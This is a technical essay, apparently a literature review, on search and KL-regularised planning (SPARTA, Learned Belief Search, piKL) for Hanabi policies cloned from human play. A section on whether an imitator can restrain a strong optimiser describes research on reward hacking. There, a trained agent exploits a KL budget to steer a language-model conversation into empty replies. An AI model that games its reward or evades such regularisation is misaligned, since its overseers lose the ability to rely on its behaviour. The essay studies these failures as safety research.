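The table gives the average scores that Lerer and colleagues reported for two-player Hanabi. DQN and SAD are policies trained by reinforcement learning, and SAD was the strongest learned policy at the time. CloneBot is a network trained to imitate SmartBot with one searcher.

| Blueprint | No search | One searcher | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
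| CloneBot | 23.32 | 24.37 | – |
| DQN | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With SAD as the blueprint, search raised the average score from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25 and the share of perfect games from 56.1% to 75.5%. Search recovered more than half of the points SAD was missing, and most of that gain came from a single searcher. One searcher also helped in larger games, raising the five-player average from 23.01 to 23.91.

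SPARTA achieves this while departing from the blueprint on only a handful of turns, according to Sokota, Farina and colleagues. That could help a program that has to stay recognisable to its partner, though these experiments did not involve people.

CloneBot is the closest of the four to an imitation policy for human play. The policy it copied averaged 24.21 and the copy averaged 23.32. Adding search to the copy raised the average to 24.37, which more than recovered the loss from imperfect copying. But CloneBot imitated one consistent program instead of many different people, and its partner was a known network. The averages don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding disasters and how much from many small improvements.

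### Learned Belief Search

SPARTA becomes impractical if there are too many possible hands to list. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the exact list with a neural network that guesses the searcher's hand. One part of this network reads the history and summarises it as a list of numbers. Another part then predicts the cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest, and takes its earlier predictions into account:

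P(c | τ) = P(c_1 | τ) × P(c_2 | τ, c_1) × … × P(c_5 | τ, c_1, …, c_4)

To sample a hand, the program draws the first card from the network's probabilities, feeds it back into the network, draws the second card, and so on. If the oldest card has been drawn as the red 5, for example, the network can learn not to predict a second red 5, since the deck contains only one. The network is trained on games in which the blueprint plays with copies of itself. The simulator has access to the true hands in these games, so the network can learn to predict them with the same kind of loss as in behavioural cloning.

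The belief network isn't constrained by the rules, so it sometimes samples impossible hands. The program discards any hand that contradicts the hints or the visible cards. If too few legal hands remain, it stops searching and plays the blueprint's move. In the version that simulated games to the end, the belief network failed completely in about 0.1% of games. The check catches only impossible hands, so a belief can pass it and still be badly wrong about which legal hands are likely.

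Learned Belief Search also shortens the rollouts. It simulates a fixed number of steps, 16 in the best version, and then adds an estimate of the points still to come:

R ≈ points scored in the simulated steps + estimated value of the position reached

Reinforcement learning produced the blueprints in these experiments and trained them to estimate values. Behavioural cloning doesn't produce a value estimate, so a program that starts from an imitation policy has to learn one separately.

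In SPARTA, each sampled hand changes what the partner would have seen since the start of the game, so the program has to replay the game to work out the state of the partner's recurrent network. Hu, Lerer and colleagues also changed the blueprint's network so that the recurrent part receives only information that both players share, while a separate part receives the cards that only one player can see. The recurrent state is then the same for all sampled hands.

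With the usual five-card hands, SPARTA took 215 seconds per game and Learned Belief Search took 47. With six-card hands the times were 1,747 and 42 seconds, and with seven-card hands SPARTA ran out of memory. Hu, Lerer and colleagues also compared the two methods on blueprints of different strength, with one searcher in each case:

| Blueprint's training | No search | SPARTA | Learned Belief Search |
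|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15.38 | 19.53 | 19.27 |
| 5 hours | 22.99 | 24.16 | 24.04 |
| 20 hours | 24.08 | 24.52 | 24.48 |
| 72 hours, larger network | 24.42 | 24.66 | 24.62 |

The learned version kept most of SPARTA's gain at every level. The theorem does not cover this version, since its beliefs and values are both approximate. When both players used it independently on the 20-hour blueprint, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34, again because each player computed its beliefs as if its partner were not searching.

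Search added more than four points to the weakest blueprint and about a quarter of a point to the strongest. This is encouraging for imitation policies, which tend to be weak in self-play. But even exact search left the weakest team below 20 points. The partner still made half of the moves without searching, and the rollouts estimated each move's value with everyone playing badly afterward. An imitation policy that often collapses would distort these estimates in the same way.

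More recent programs combine the same parts. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program built mainly for the board game Stratego. Ataraxos samples hidden information from a belief network, simulates play from there and uses the estimated values to adjust its policy for the current move. In two-player Hanabi, search raised its average score from 24.454 to 24.654.

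However, search is no longer necessary for the highest self-play scores. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes a network that averages 24.78 without search, higher than every earlier program that used it. The network keeps a separate record for each colour and rank instead of a single memory for the whole game. It learned from billions of steps of self-play, so its score does not show how to make a policy cloned from people safer.

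### Gains that need both players to change

A search that changes one move and follows the blueprint otherwise cannot find improvements that depend on the partner changing too. Suppose a team averages 20 points with its current meaning for a hint, and would average 21 if both players switched to a new meaning. If only one of them switches, they misunderstand each other and average 17. Each player's search assumes that the other will keep the old meaning, so it compares 17 with 20 and keeps the old meaning too.

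Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, explain that improving one player at a time leads to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, but that this equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best policy for the team. Tian, Gong and Jiang, in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, observe that such methods often get stuck this way in cooperative games. The problem appears even in very small games. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues tested five standard learning methods on the six games of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, and none solved more than four. A method that planned for the whole team, using only information all players share, solved all six.

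A real example from Hanabi is the finesse, which needs at least three players. Player 1 sees that player 2's newest card is playable and that player 3 holds the card that goes on top of it. Player 1 hints at player 3's card as if it were already playable. Player 2 sees that it is not, concludes that their own newest card must be the missing one, and plays it. If the blueprint does not contain this inference, player 2 does something else in SPARTA's simulated games, and player 3 may then play the hinted card too early and lose a life. The search will therefore reject a hint that would have worked with a partner who understood it.

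Checking all joint changes directly is infeasible. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, estimate that a search over two moves, one for each player, would have to consider about 20^20 joint policies, or 10^26. There are already that many ways to assign one of 20 replies to each of 20 possible moves.

An alternative is to retrain the policy during the game. The program copies the blueprint network, simulates the next few moves many times from the current belief, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the copy to these situations. Because the network generalises between similar situations, the search does not have to examine each one separately. The program then compares the adjusted copy with the blueprint in 10,000 simulated games and uses the copy for the next few moves only if it is better by a set margin.

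Starting from one blueprint that averaged 24.23, Fickinger and colleagues obtained 24.61 with SPARTA and 24.62 with joint fine-tuning, which is no real difference. When they made the game harder by allowing two hint tokens instead of eight, the averages were 22.99 without search, 23.67 with SPARTA and 23.76 with joint fine-tuning. The 0.09-point difference between the two methods is less than twice the statistical error, but the share of perfect games rose more clearly, from 26.87% with SPARTA to 31.01% with joint fine-tuning. Joint changes therefore seem to help, at least when hints are scarce, though joint fine-tuning took 180 seconds per move.

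Another approach lets every player search at once but limits how far each may deviate from the blueprint. Sokota, Farina and colleagues proved that small enough deviations never lower the team's score if the values are exact. Their version scored 24.62 and took about two seconds per move, compared with 450 seconds for SPARTA with two searchers. Each player still evaluates moves assuming that the others follow the blueprint, so the method does not plan a finesse that the blueprint lacks.

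Joint fine-tuning is hard to use with people. Fickinger and colleagues ran the search once per turn and gave the new policy to both players, but a human partner cannot receive a new policy mid-game. A person could follow a joint change only if they can work out its purpose from the move itself, as with a finesse. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) presents a planner for such moves and tests it with a behaviour-cloned blueprint. Before each move, the planner checks whether an earlier player made a move to which the blueprint assigns low probability, since this may be a signal to respond unusually. The planner improved the average score both in positions that allow a finesse and in whole games. With an imitation policy, though, an improbable move can also be a mistake, or an ordinary hint from someone who learned other conventions.

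## Keeping the search close to human play

A search that always takes the move with the highest simulated value will make many moves that no person would expect. Sensible moves in Hanabi usually have similar values, so small errors in the estimates can change which one ranks highest. With 500 rollouts per move and a standard deviation of four points in the final scores, the estimated difference between two moves is typically off by about 0.25 points. The search can reject a move that nearly everyone would make for one that looks 0.1 points better by chance. When Jacob and colleagues ran SPARTA on an imitation policy without any penalty, it matched the human's move only about a quarter of the time.

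A human partner will look for a reason behind an odd move. If the program gives a hint only because it scored slightly better in simulation, the partner may read it as "play this" and lose a life. The simulated value of an odd move is also less reliable, because the imitation policy that stands in for the partner has seen few such moves. Hu and colleagues raise this problem for best responses and conclude that, when the expected gain is slight, a program should lean towards what people usually do.

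An odd move also leads to an unfamiliar history, where the partner, the policy network and the belief network may all do worse. A search that makes odd moves would therefore create more of the unfamiliar histories it is meant to protect against. Jacob and colleagues addressed this with piKL, which penalises the search for departing from an anchor policy, usually the imitation policy. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the penalty uses to measure the departure.

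### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Let π be the anchor policy and p the policy that the search might follow on the current turn. The divergence of p from π is

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a) / π(a))

The divergence is the average evidence per move, when p chooses the moves, that an observer would have for their coming from p rather than π. The evidence from a move is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under π. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

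In the game with 18 points and one life left, the imitation policy gives the fatal play a probability of 0.90 and the safe discard 0.02. A policy that always plays the card has a divergence from the imitation policy of ln(1/0.90), or about 0.1 nats. One that always discards has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9 nats, which would be infinite if the imitation policy gave the discard a probability of zero.

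The order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines which deviations it penalises most. KL(p ‖ π), which piKL uses, mainly penalises the policy p for making moves that the anchor π avoids. KL(π ‖ p), which Dizdarević and colleagues used to train their human proxies, mainly penalises p for dropping moves that the anchor makes.

### The piKL rule

On each turn, piKL looks for the policy p that maximises

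Σ_a p(a) Q(τ, a) − λ KL(p ‖ π)

The first term is the expected number of points still to come, and λ is the price in points of one nat of divergence. Since Q/λ is the logarithm of exp(Q/λ), the two terms combine into one sum:

−λ Σ_a p(a) ln[ p(a) / (π(a | τ) exp(Q(τ, a)/λ)) ]

This looks like a divergence, except that the quantities π(a | τ) exp(Q(τ, a)/λ) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper policy p*, and the objective becomes

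λ ln Z − λ KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore p* itself:

P(a) ∝ π(a | τ) × exp(Q(τ, a)/λ)

This is the piKL rule for Hanabi. If λ is very large, the exponential factor is close to 1 for every move, so the program follows the anchor. If λ is close to zero, the move with the highest value gets almost all the probability.

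The program can sample a move from P or take the most probable one. Jacob and colleagues note that players in a fully cooperative game lose nothing by being predictable, because they have no opponent to keep guessing. The most probable move is the one with the highest Q(τ, a) + λ ln π(a | τ). It never has a lower simulated value than the most probable move under the anchor policy π, because no move has a higher anchor probability to make up for a lower value.

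The rule also limits how far the search can move from the anchor. Following the anchor exactly incurs no penalty, so any departure has to gain at least λ points per nat of divergence. The gain is at most 25 points in any position, so the divergence is at most 25/λ nats per turn, or 12.5 at λ = 2. Jacob and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for games in which all players move at once.

Staying close to the blueprint also helps when both players search independently, because each assumes the other follows the blueprint. Jacob and colleagues found that in self-play without the penalty, letting the second player search too lowered the score, but with the penalty it raised the score.

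### When the search overrides the anchor

Suppose the anchor prefers move a and the search is considering move b. The greedy rule picks b over a if

Q(b) + λ ln π(b) > Q(a) + λ ln π(a)

which rearranges to

Q(b) − Q(a) > λ ln(π(a) / π(b))

The left side is the number of points b gains in simulation, and the right side is the threshold this gain must exceed.

In the example, discarding is worth 13.7 points more than playing, but the anchor gives playing 45 times the probability of discarding. The logarithm of 45 is about 3.8. At λ = 2 the threshold is 7.6 points, so the search discards. At λ = 10 it is 38 points, so the program makes the play even though the simulations correctly showed it to be fatal. The search switches from discarding to playing at a λ of about 3.6.

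Sampling is less safe than the greedy rule. At λ = 2, the rule makes the discard about 21 times as probable as the play, so a program that sampled between these two moves would still lose the game about 4.5% of the time.

### The choice of λ

λ is measured in points, so its size depends on how a game is scored. Jacob and colleagues used much larger values of λ in Hanabi than in Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game where scores run only from 0 to 1. The table gives the threshold in points for three strengths of preference.

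| λ | Anchor prefers a to b by 2 to 1 | By 45 to 1 | By 9,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 38.1 | 91.0 |

At λ = 2, even a mild human preference usually determines the choice between moves that differ by a point or less, but a loss of 13.7 points outweighs a strong preference. This is why Hu and colleagues could use this setting, which they call high regularisation, in games with people.

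To imitate players of different strengths, they generated games with other values of λ, drawn from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Lower values produce stronger play. While training the best response, they set λ to 0.1, which does little more than break ties in favour of the human move.

A single λ also assumes that a human move becomes exponentially less likely as it loses more points. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead drew λ from a probability distribution. This left more room for occasional large mistakes, and their program played better in practice. It assumed this mixture for the other players but used a low λ for its own moves. The same distinction makes sense in Hanabi, because expecting a partner to make mistakes gives a program no reason to make them too.

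Too strong a penalty for departing from human play can prevent the policy from correcting catastrophic moves. When Dizdarević and colleagues varied the penalty in training, zero-score games reappeared at weights above 0.20, with 3 of 5,000 games at 0.30, 21 at 0.50 and 113 at 0.70. Their weight is not comparable with λ in piKL, partly because it also scales down the reward.

### An overconfident anchor

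Hu and colleagues argue that λ can be high because catastrophic moves have much lower values than the alternatives. That difference in value is the left side of the override condition, and in Hanabi it can never exceed 25 points. The right side has no limit, because a network can assign one move a million times the probability of another.

Suppose discarding is the only safe move and the anchor gives it a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02. The play is then 9,000 times as likely as the discard under the anchor, and the threshold at λ = 2 rises to 18.2 points. The simulations correctly estimate that playing loses 13.7 points, but that is below the threshold, so the program plays the card and the team scores zero. At this λ, the program makes this mistake whenever the anchor gives the discard a probability below about 0.00095.

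This failure is less likely when there are several safe moves, since only one of them has to clear its threshold. If all 19 other moves were as good as the discard, the anchor would have to give the fatal play more than 98% probability to keep the search from choosing any of them. The dangerous positions have few safe moves, and the anchor gives all of them very low probability.

The anchor is a neural network, and its training does not ensure that it becomes less certain in unfamiliar histories. In Hu and colleagues' final program the anchor is the best response, and best responses can be extremely confident. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response on the small data set, and its loss when predicting human moves in two-player games was 10.82, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00002 for the move the person made. At λ = 2, such a move would need an advantage of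 nearly 22 points over a move to which the network gave a probability near 1. Hu and colleagues trained their best response differently and with a penalty, so its probabilities may be less extreme.

Robotics experiments provide direct evidence of this failure. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied cloned policies for tasks such as opening a door with a simulated hand. These policies output an average action and a spread around it that represents their uncertainty. The spread was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero elsewhere, even though the policies had no data there. The divergence grows with the inverse square of the spread, so the penalty pulled the new policy strongly towards poor actions.

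A minimum spread kept the penalty finite, but training still pulled the policy towards the clone's poor actions. Rudner and colleagues got much better results when they replaced the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

A minimum probability might help more in Hanabi, where the program compares at most 20 moves and only the ratio of their probabilities matters. Suppose the anchor mixes 95% network with 5% uniform choice over 20 moves. The discard's probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0026, the threshold at λ = 2 falls from 18.2 to 11.6 points, and the search discards. But the mixture also limits every threshold to about 12 points, so if the simulation overrated a move by more than that, the penalty could not prevent the program from making it, however strange it would look to a person.

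### Can an imitator restrain a strong optimiser?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a penalty for departing from an imitator can fail for the opposite reason, because the imitator is too uncertain. They make four assumptions:

- The imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner. It considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter programs.
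- The optimiser is strong enough to find nearly optimal policies.
- The reward is imperfect, so nearly maximal reward means a bad outcome.
- The penalty takes the form of a limit on the total divergence over the optimiser's lifetime.

The proof starts with any program that explains the human data. Someone could add a few instructions so that it behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximal reward. Before the event, both programs predict the same moves, so no amount of data can tell them apart. The two rules for the doomed 2 pose the same problem on a small scale, because they agree on every recorded game.

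The longer program starts with less weight but keeps its share. If the added instructions take 20 bits, that share is at least 2^−20, about one in a million. An optimiser can therefore adopt the reward-seeking behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, because that part of the imitator predicts everything the optimiser does from then on. The penalty depends on how simply the event and the goal can be described, not on how long the behaviour lasts. More data helps only as the simple events that have not happened yet occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this works extraordinarily slowly.

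They also tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the anchor. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a total budget of 20 nats per conversation and used much of it early to establish mutual silence, which then took almost none of the budget to maintain. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons. The experiment confirms that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, even within a small budget. It does not test the further claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general.

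The objection applies only partly to Hanabi. The players want a high score, so the third assumption fails for the real score. It could hold for the simulated score, which a search can raise by exploiting errors in its model of the partner. But piKL is a weak optimiser. It changes one move at a time and the penalty applies again on every turn, so it cannot incur the penalty once for a new strategy and then follow that strategy freely for the rest of the game.

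Hanabi's limited range of scores also helps. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can work well if large errors in the reward are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are too common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the anchor. Errors in Hanabi values are bounded, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but they can still override the anchor's preference. At λ = 2, overrating a move by 10 points is enough to overcome an anchor preference of 148 to 1.

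In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that penalties of this kind also block good results reached by unusual means. For example, a chess win deserves a reward even if it involved moves that the person giving the reward would never have considered. Another commenter replies that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. In Hanabi, the scoring rules stay the same in unfamiliar histories, which is a reason to trust the values, but how a partner will interpret a strange move is much harder to extrapolate.

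Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true demonstrator, a penalty based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly, but *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related, practical method. It samples from a group of models, tends to reject outputs to which some of them assign low probability, and abstains after too many rejections. A Hanabi player can't abstain, because the game requires a move on every turn.

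Pessimism would not fix an overconfident anchor either. Suppose one network gives the fatal play a probability of 0.90 and the safe discard 0.0001, while a second gives them 0.30 and 0.40. Taking the lower probability for each move leaves 0.30 and 0.0001. The threshold at λ = 2 is then 16 points, and the program still makes the fatal play. Averaging the networks gives 0.60 and about 0.20, which lowers the threshold to 2.2 points and saves the game. But averaging also makes it easier for a search with wrong values to choose a move that one of the networks had correctly given a very low probability.

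## Why a few simulated steps may be enough

Hu and colleagues could set λ high because they expected a few simulated steps to make the worst mistakes look far worse than the alternatives. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The worst moves do their damage within a few turns.
2. The simulator registers the damage even if the policy did not predict it.
3. The damage is too large for random variation between rollouts to hide.
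4. The player has a safer move.

Hu and colleagues do not defend the reliability of the simulator or the existence of a safer move.

### When mistakes cost points

A team loses points it has scored only when it loses its third life, so every collapse ends with a failed play by a team with one life left. If the searching player is about to make that play, simulating a single step can reveal the failure. Other mistakes lower the score later, and some lower it by far less.

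| Mistake | When the team loses points | Largest loss | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed play with one life left | At once | Every point scored | One step and a good guess at the card |
| Failed play with more lives left | When later failures use up the other lives, if they do | Every point scored | Many steps, or a value estimate that accounts for lives |
| Discarding the last copy of a card | When the stack reaches the missing card | 1 to 5 points | Many steps, or a value estimate that accounts for the discards |
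| Misleading hint | Often on the partner's next turn | Every point scored, if one life is left | Two steps and a partner model that reads the hint correctly |

A failed play with two or three lives left doesn't lower the score at the time, but it makes a later collapse more likely. The expected loss depends on how reliably the team plays afterwards. Suppose further failed plays occur independently, one per game on average, and a team that survives finishes with 20 points. Dropping from three lives to two raises the chance of collapse from 8% to 26%, which lowers the expected score by about 3.7 points. If the team averages only 0.1 further failures, the same drop lowers it by less than 0.1 points. A search of a few steps will rarely reach those later failures, so its value estimate has to reflect how much a life is worth.

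Discarding the last copy of a card makes that card and all higher cards of its colour unplayable. For a card of rank r, this lowers the maximum score by up to 6 − r points, or up to one point for a 5 and five for a 1. In a simulated game, the loss appears only when the players would have needed the card, perhaps 20 turns later.

Suppose a card is the last blue 3 in 40% of the sampled hands, so discarding it lowers the maximum score by 1.2 points on average. At λ = 2, that difference overrides the anchor only if the anchor prefers the discard by less than 1.8 to 1. The search will therefore fail to prevent many of these mistakes even if its value estimates are perfect. This is consistent with the argument of Hu and colleagues, which concerns only the worst moves.

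A misleading hint can cause damage within two steps, but a simulation will show this only if the simulated partner interprets the hint as the real one would. People infer much more from hints than the hints literally state. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, examined 9,017 plays from human games on hanab.live. For each play, they computed the exact probability that the card would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted.

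The difference reached 61 points for plays made just after a colour hint about a different card. Fukushima and Puphal compared people with five levels of off-belief learning, whose higher levels rely more on conventions. Even at the highest level, this difference was only about 14 points. Such plays make up under 3% of the human total, and the people studied follow a convention system that their community teaches. But the plays illustrate how a person can respond to a hint by playing a card that a simulated partner would leave alone.

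Suppose that, with one life left, the simulated partner always responds safely to a hint and the games average 20 points. If the real partner would play a wrong card 30% of the time, ending the game with zero points, the hint is worth only 14 points on average. Simulating more games would not reveal this six-point difference, because the simulated partner never makes the mistake.

In chess, sampled games can be slow to reveal serious mistakes. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) discusses "traps", wrong moves that give the opponent a relatively simple winning strategy. Traps are common even in grandmaster games, but finding them takes a fairly deep, systematic search. If the winning line requires two particular replies, each out of 30 possible moves, random play will follow it in only one game in 900. Hanabi has no opponent looking for such replies, so the right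 measure of a move's value is an average over the partner's likely moves, though it is hard to know which moves are likely.

### What the simulator registers

The simulator scores a play by comparing the sampled card with the stacks, so the policy's confidence in the play doesn't affect the score. A failed play with one life left ends the simulated game, so the search doesn't need to estimate what would have followed. The score is correct for the sampled hand, but the search can still miss the danger if a poor belief leads it to sample the wrong hands.

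The policy does affect the rest of the simulated game, and this can shrink the gap between a fatal move and a safe one. In the game with 18 points and one life left, the policy wants to play a doubtful card. If the search discards a different card instead, the simulated policy may play the doubtful one on its next turn. Let d be the share of simulated games in which it does so, with the same average result of 6.3 points. The simulated advantage of discarding is then

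20 − [(1 − d) × 20 + d × 6.3] = 13.7d points less than before, or 13.7(1 − d) in total

If the policy repeats the mistake in 90% of the simulated games, the advantage falls from 13.7 points to about 1.4. At λ = 2 the threshold in this example is 7.6 points, so the search makes the fatal play whenever d is above about 0.45. The real program would search again on its next turn and might avoid the mistake, but its rollouts do not include that search. The program can solve the problem by discarding the doubtful card so that the policy can no longer play it, provided the anchor gives that discard enough probability.

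A poor policy can still produce useful rollouts if it plays equally badly after every candidate move. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested an extreme case in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They calculated the value of each move in 155 single-player environments without chance events, including short versions of Atari games, assuming that all later moves would be random. Always choosing the highest-valued move was optimal in 104 of them. The other 51 required either more planning or a better policy for the rest of the game. Hanabi differs from these environments in having hidden cards and a partner, and the repeated mistake described above harms some candidate moves more than others.

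### Noise in the rollouts

Hu and colleagues used 5,000 rollouts per turn in their games with people, divided equally among the legal moves. With all 20 moves legal, each gets 250. If the results for one move have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error of their average is

8 / √250 ≈ 0.5 points

A standard deviation of eight points is a reasonable assumption. The standard errors that Jacob and colleagues reported for 4,000 self-play games with their imitation policy imply a standard deviation of about 9.5 points when the policy samples its moves and 6.3 when it always takes the most likely one. The doubtful play in the example leads to 21 points 30% of the time and zero otherwise, which alone gives a standard deviation of 9.6 points and a standard error of 0.6.

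If each move's average has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the estimated difference between two moves has a standard error of about 0.7. The true gap is 13.7 points, but the search also has to overcome the penalty, which offsets 7.6 of those points at λ = 2. The remaining 6.1 points are more than eight standard errors, so noise will almost never cause the program to make this fatal play.

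Lerer and colleagues reduce the noise further by testing every move on the same sampled hands. A favourable hand then tends to raise the scores of all moves, so its effect partly cancels out when the search compares them. If the results for two moves had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 points.

Their proof also contains a tighter bound than the one in their theorem, and it holds for any spread of scores within the allowed range:

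average loss from one turn of search ≤ Δ √(|A| / N) × √(2 ln(2|A|))

Here Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| the number of moves and N the total number of rollouts. With a range of 25 points, 20 moves and 5,000 rollouts, the bound is 4.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the simpler version. The tighter bound is still far more than the likely loss, but well below the number of points lost in a typical collapse.

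Small differences are much harder to detect. If one move is truly one point better than another and the standard error of the difference is 0.7, the search ranks them wrongly about 8% of the time. In backgammon, good moves often differ by only 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, estimated that a program needs at least 10,000 simulated games per move to find the best one. They ran their experiments on supercomputers in the 1990s.

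As expected, Jacob and colleagues found that their penalised search on an imitation policy avoided many mistakes and was especially good at preventing the loss of all lives, which they attributed to the much larger differences in value in those positions. This was a qualitative judgement from reading games, but it concerns an imitation policy, the kind of policy at issue here.

### Whether a safer move exists

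The rules of Hanabi never force anyone to play a card. A team with fewer than eight hint tokens can discard, and a team with all eight can give a hint. The searching player therefore always has a legal move that cannot itself lose a life. If that move is a discard, it lowers the maximum score by at most five points. The premise therefore holds for the player's own fatal plays when the team has one life left, although the anchor may still give every safe move too little probability for the search to choose any of them.

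The premise can fail if the partner is about to make the fatal play. Suppose the partner has misread an earlier hint, the team has one life left and no hint tokens remain. The searching player can see that the partner's card is wrong but cannot give a hint to correct the mistake. Discarding returns a token, but the partner moves before the player can use it. Unless the player can make a successful play that also makes the partner's card playable, the team will lose its last life whatever the player does.

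Simulating a few steps on the previous turn could have revealed this danger while the team still had a token, but only if the simulated partner made the same misreading. Some dangers can also be avoided only if both players change their plans together, and a search over one player's moves cannot find such a joint change.

### How far ahead the search needs to look

The best evidence on how many steps are needed comes from the 2021 experiments with Learned Belief Search. Hu, Lerer and colleagues varied the rollout length from one step to the full game, using the four blueprints from their comparison with SPARTA. One player searched, with 10,000 rollouts per turn. Rollouts that stopped before the end of the game ended with the blueprint's value estimate.

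The table gives average scores over 5,000 games. The last column shows the share of SPARTA's improvement that each version achieved, averaged over the three weaker blueprints. The times also apply only to these three blueprints, because the fourth used a larger network.

| Steps simulated | Seconds per game | 1 hour of training | 5 hours | 20 hours | 72 hours, larger network | Share of SPARTA's gain |
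|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | under 1 | 15.38 | 22.99 | 24.08 | 24.42 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 17.99 | 23.69 | 24.26 | 24.43 | 55% |
| 2 | 9 | 18.26 | 23.81 | 24.35 | 24.44 | 67% |
| 4 | 14 | 18.75 | 23.95 | 24.41 | 24.55 | 79% |
| 8 | 25 | 19.14 | 24.03 | 24.43 | 24.59 | 86% |
| 16 | 47 | 19.27 | 24.04 | 24.48 | 24.62 | 91% |
| To the end | 121 | 18.88 | 23.95 | 24.42 | 24.59 | 81% |
| SPARTA, to the end | 215 | 19.53 | 24.16 | 24.52 | 24.66 | 100% |

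One step produced more than half of the average gain, and four steps produced about four fifths. The weakest blueprint gained 2.61 points from one step and 3.89 from 16, so the first step provided two thirds of its improvement. For the 20-hour blueprint, the first step provided less than half. The strongest blueprint gained 0.20 points from 16 steps but only 0.01 from one, which is within the statistical error.

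This pattern fits the argument. A weak policy makes many crude mistakes that a short search can correct, while a strong policy's remaining mistakes take longer to show their effects. But the experiment did not measure crude mistakes directly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues reported average scores, not the number of games that ended at zero, so the gains could also include many small improvements.

Some of the benefit of a one-step search may also come from taking the hidden cards into account more carefully, rather than from looking ahead. The blueprint chooses a move directly from the history, while the search samples possible hands and averages each move's value over them.

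Sixteen steps is about a quarter of a typical human two-player game, which is arguably more than "a few". Longer rollouts also take more time, so Hu, Lerer and colleagues ran a second test that kept the total number of simulated steps per turn fixed. They started with 128,000 one-step rollouts per turn and halved the number of rollouts each time they doubled the length. Rollouts of 16 steps still gave the best score.

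### Why full-length rollouts did slightly worse

With learned beliefs, playing every rollout to the end gave lower scores than stopping after 16 steps. The difference was 0.39 points for the weakest blueprint, about nine times the statistical error, but only 0.03 to 0.09 points for the others.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues suggest that full-length rollouts make the search more likely to enter states that the blueprint rarely explored in training, where both the beliefs and the simulated play may be unreliable. Shorter rollouts end with the blueprint's value estimate, which may be low for unfamiliar states and so steer the program away from them. As evidence, they report that the belief network failed completely in 0.1% of games with full-length rollouts but in only 0.0083%, or about one game in 12,000, with shorter ones.

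Complete failures are too rare to explain the difference in scores by themselves. Even if each one lowered the score by 25 points, a rate of 0.1% would lower the average by only 0.025 points. But they could be extreme, visible cases of a more common problem, in which the network samples legal hands but gives them the wrong probabilities.

Noise is another possible cause. Tesauro and Galperin note that short rollouts vary less because they contain fewer random events and end with an estimate instead of a real result. But SPARTA, which had exact beliefs, also played its rollouts to the end, with the same number per turn, and scored highest of all. Nobody ran SPARTA with 16-step rollouts, so the experiment does not show how much noise lowered either method's score.

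Research on other planning problems has found a similar trade-off. *POMRL* (2022) explains that a planner with an inaccurate model of its environment can do best with a short horizon, and that the best horizon grows as the model improves. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that looking further ahead in simulated control tasks does not always help, because prediction errors accumulate. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner that looked five steps ahead earned more reward and needed fewer safety interventions than one that looked one step ahead. Looking nine steps ahead eventually gave the same performance as five.

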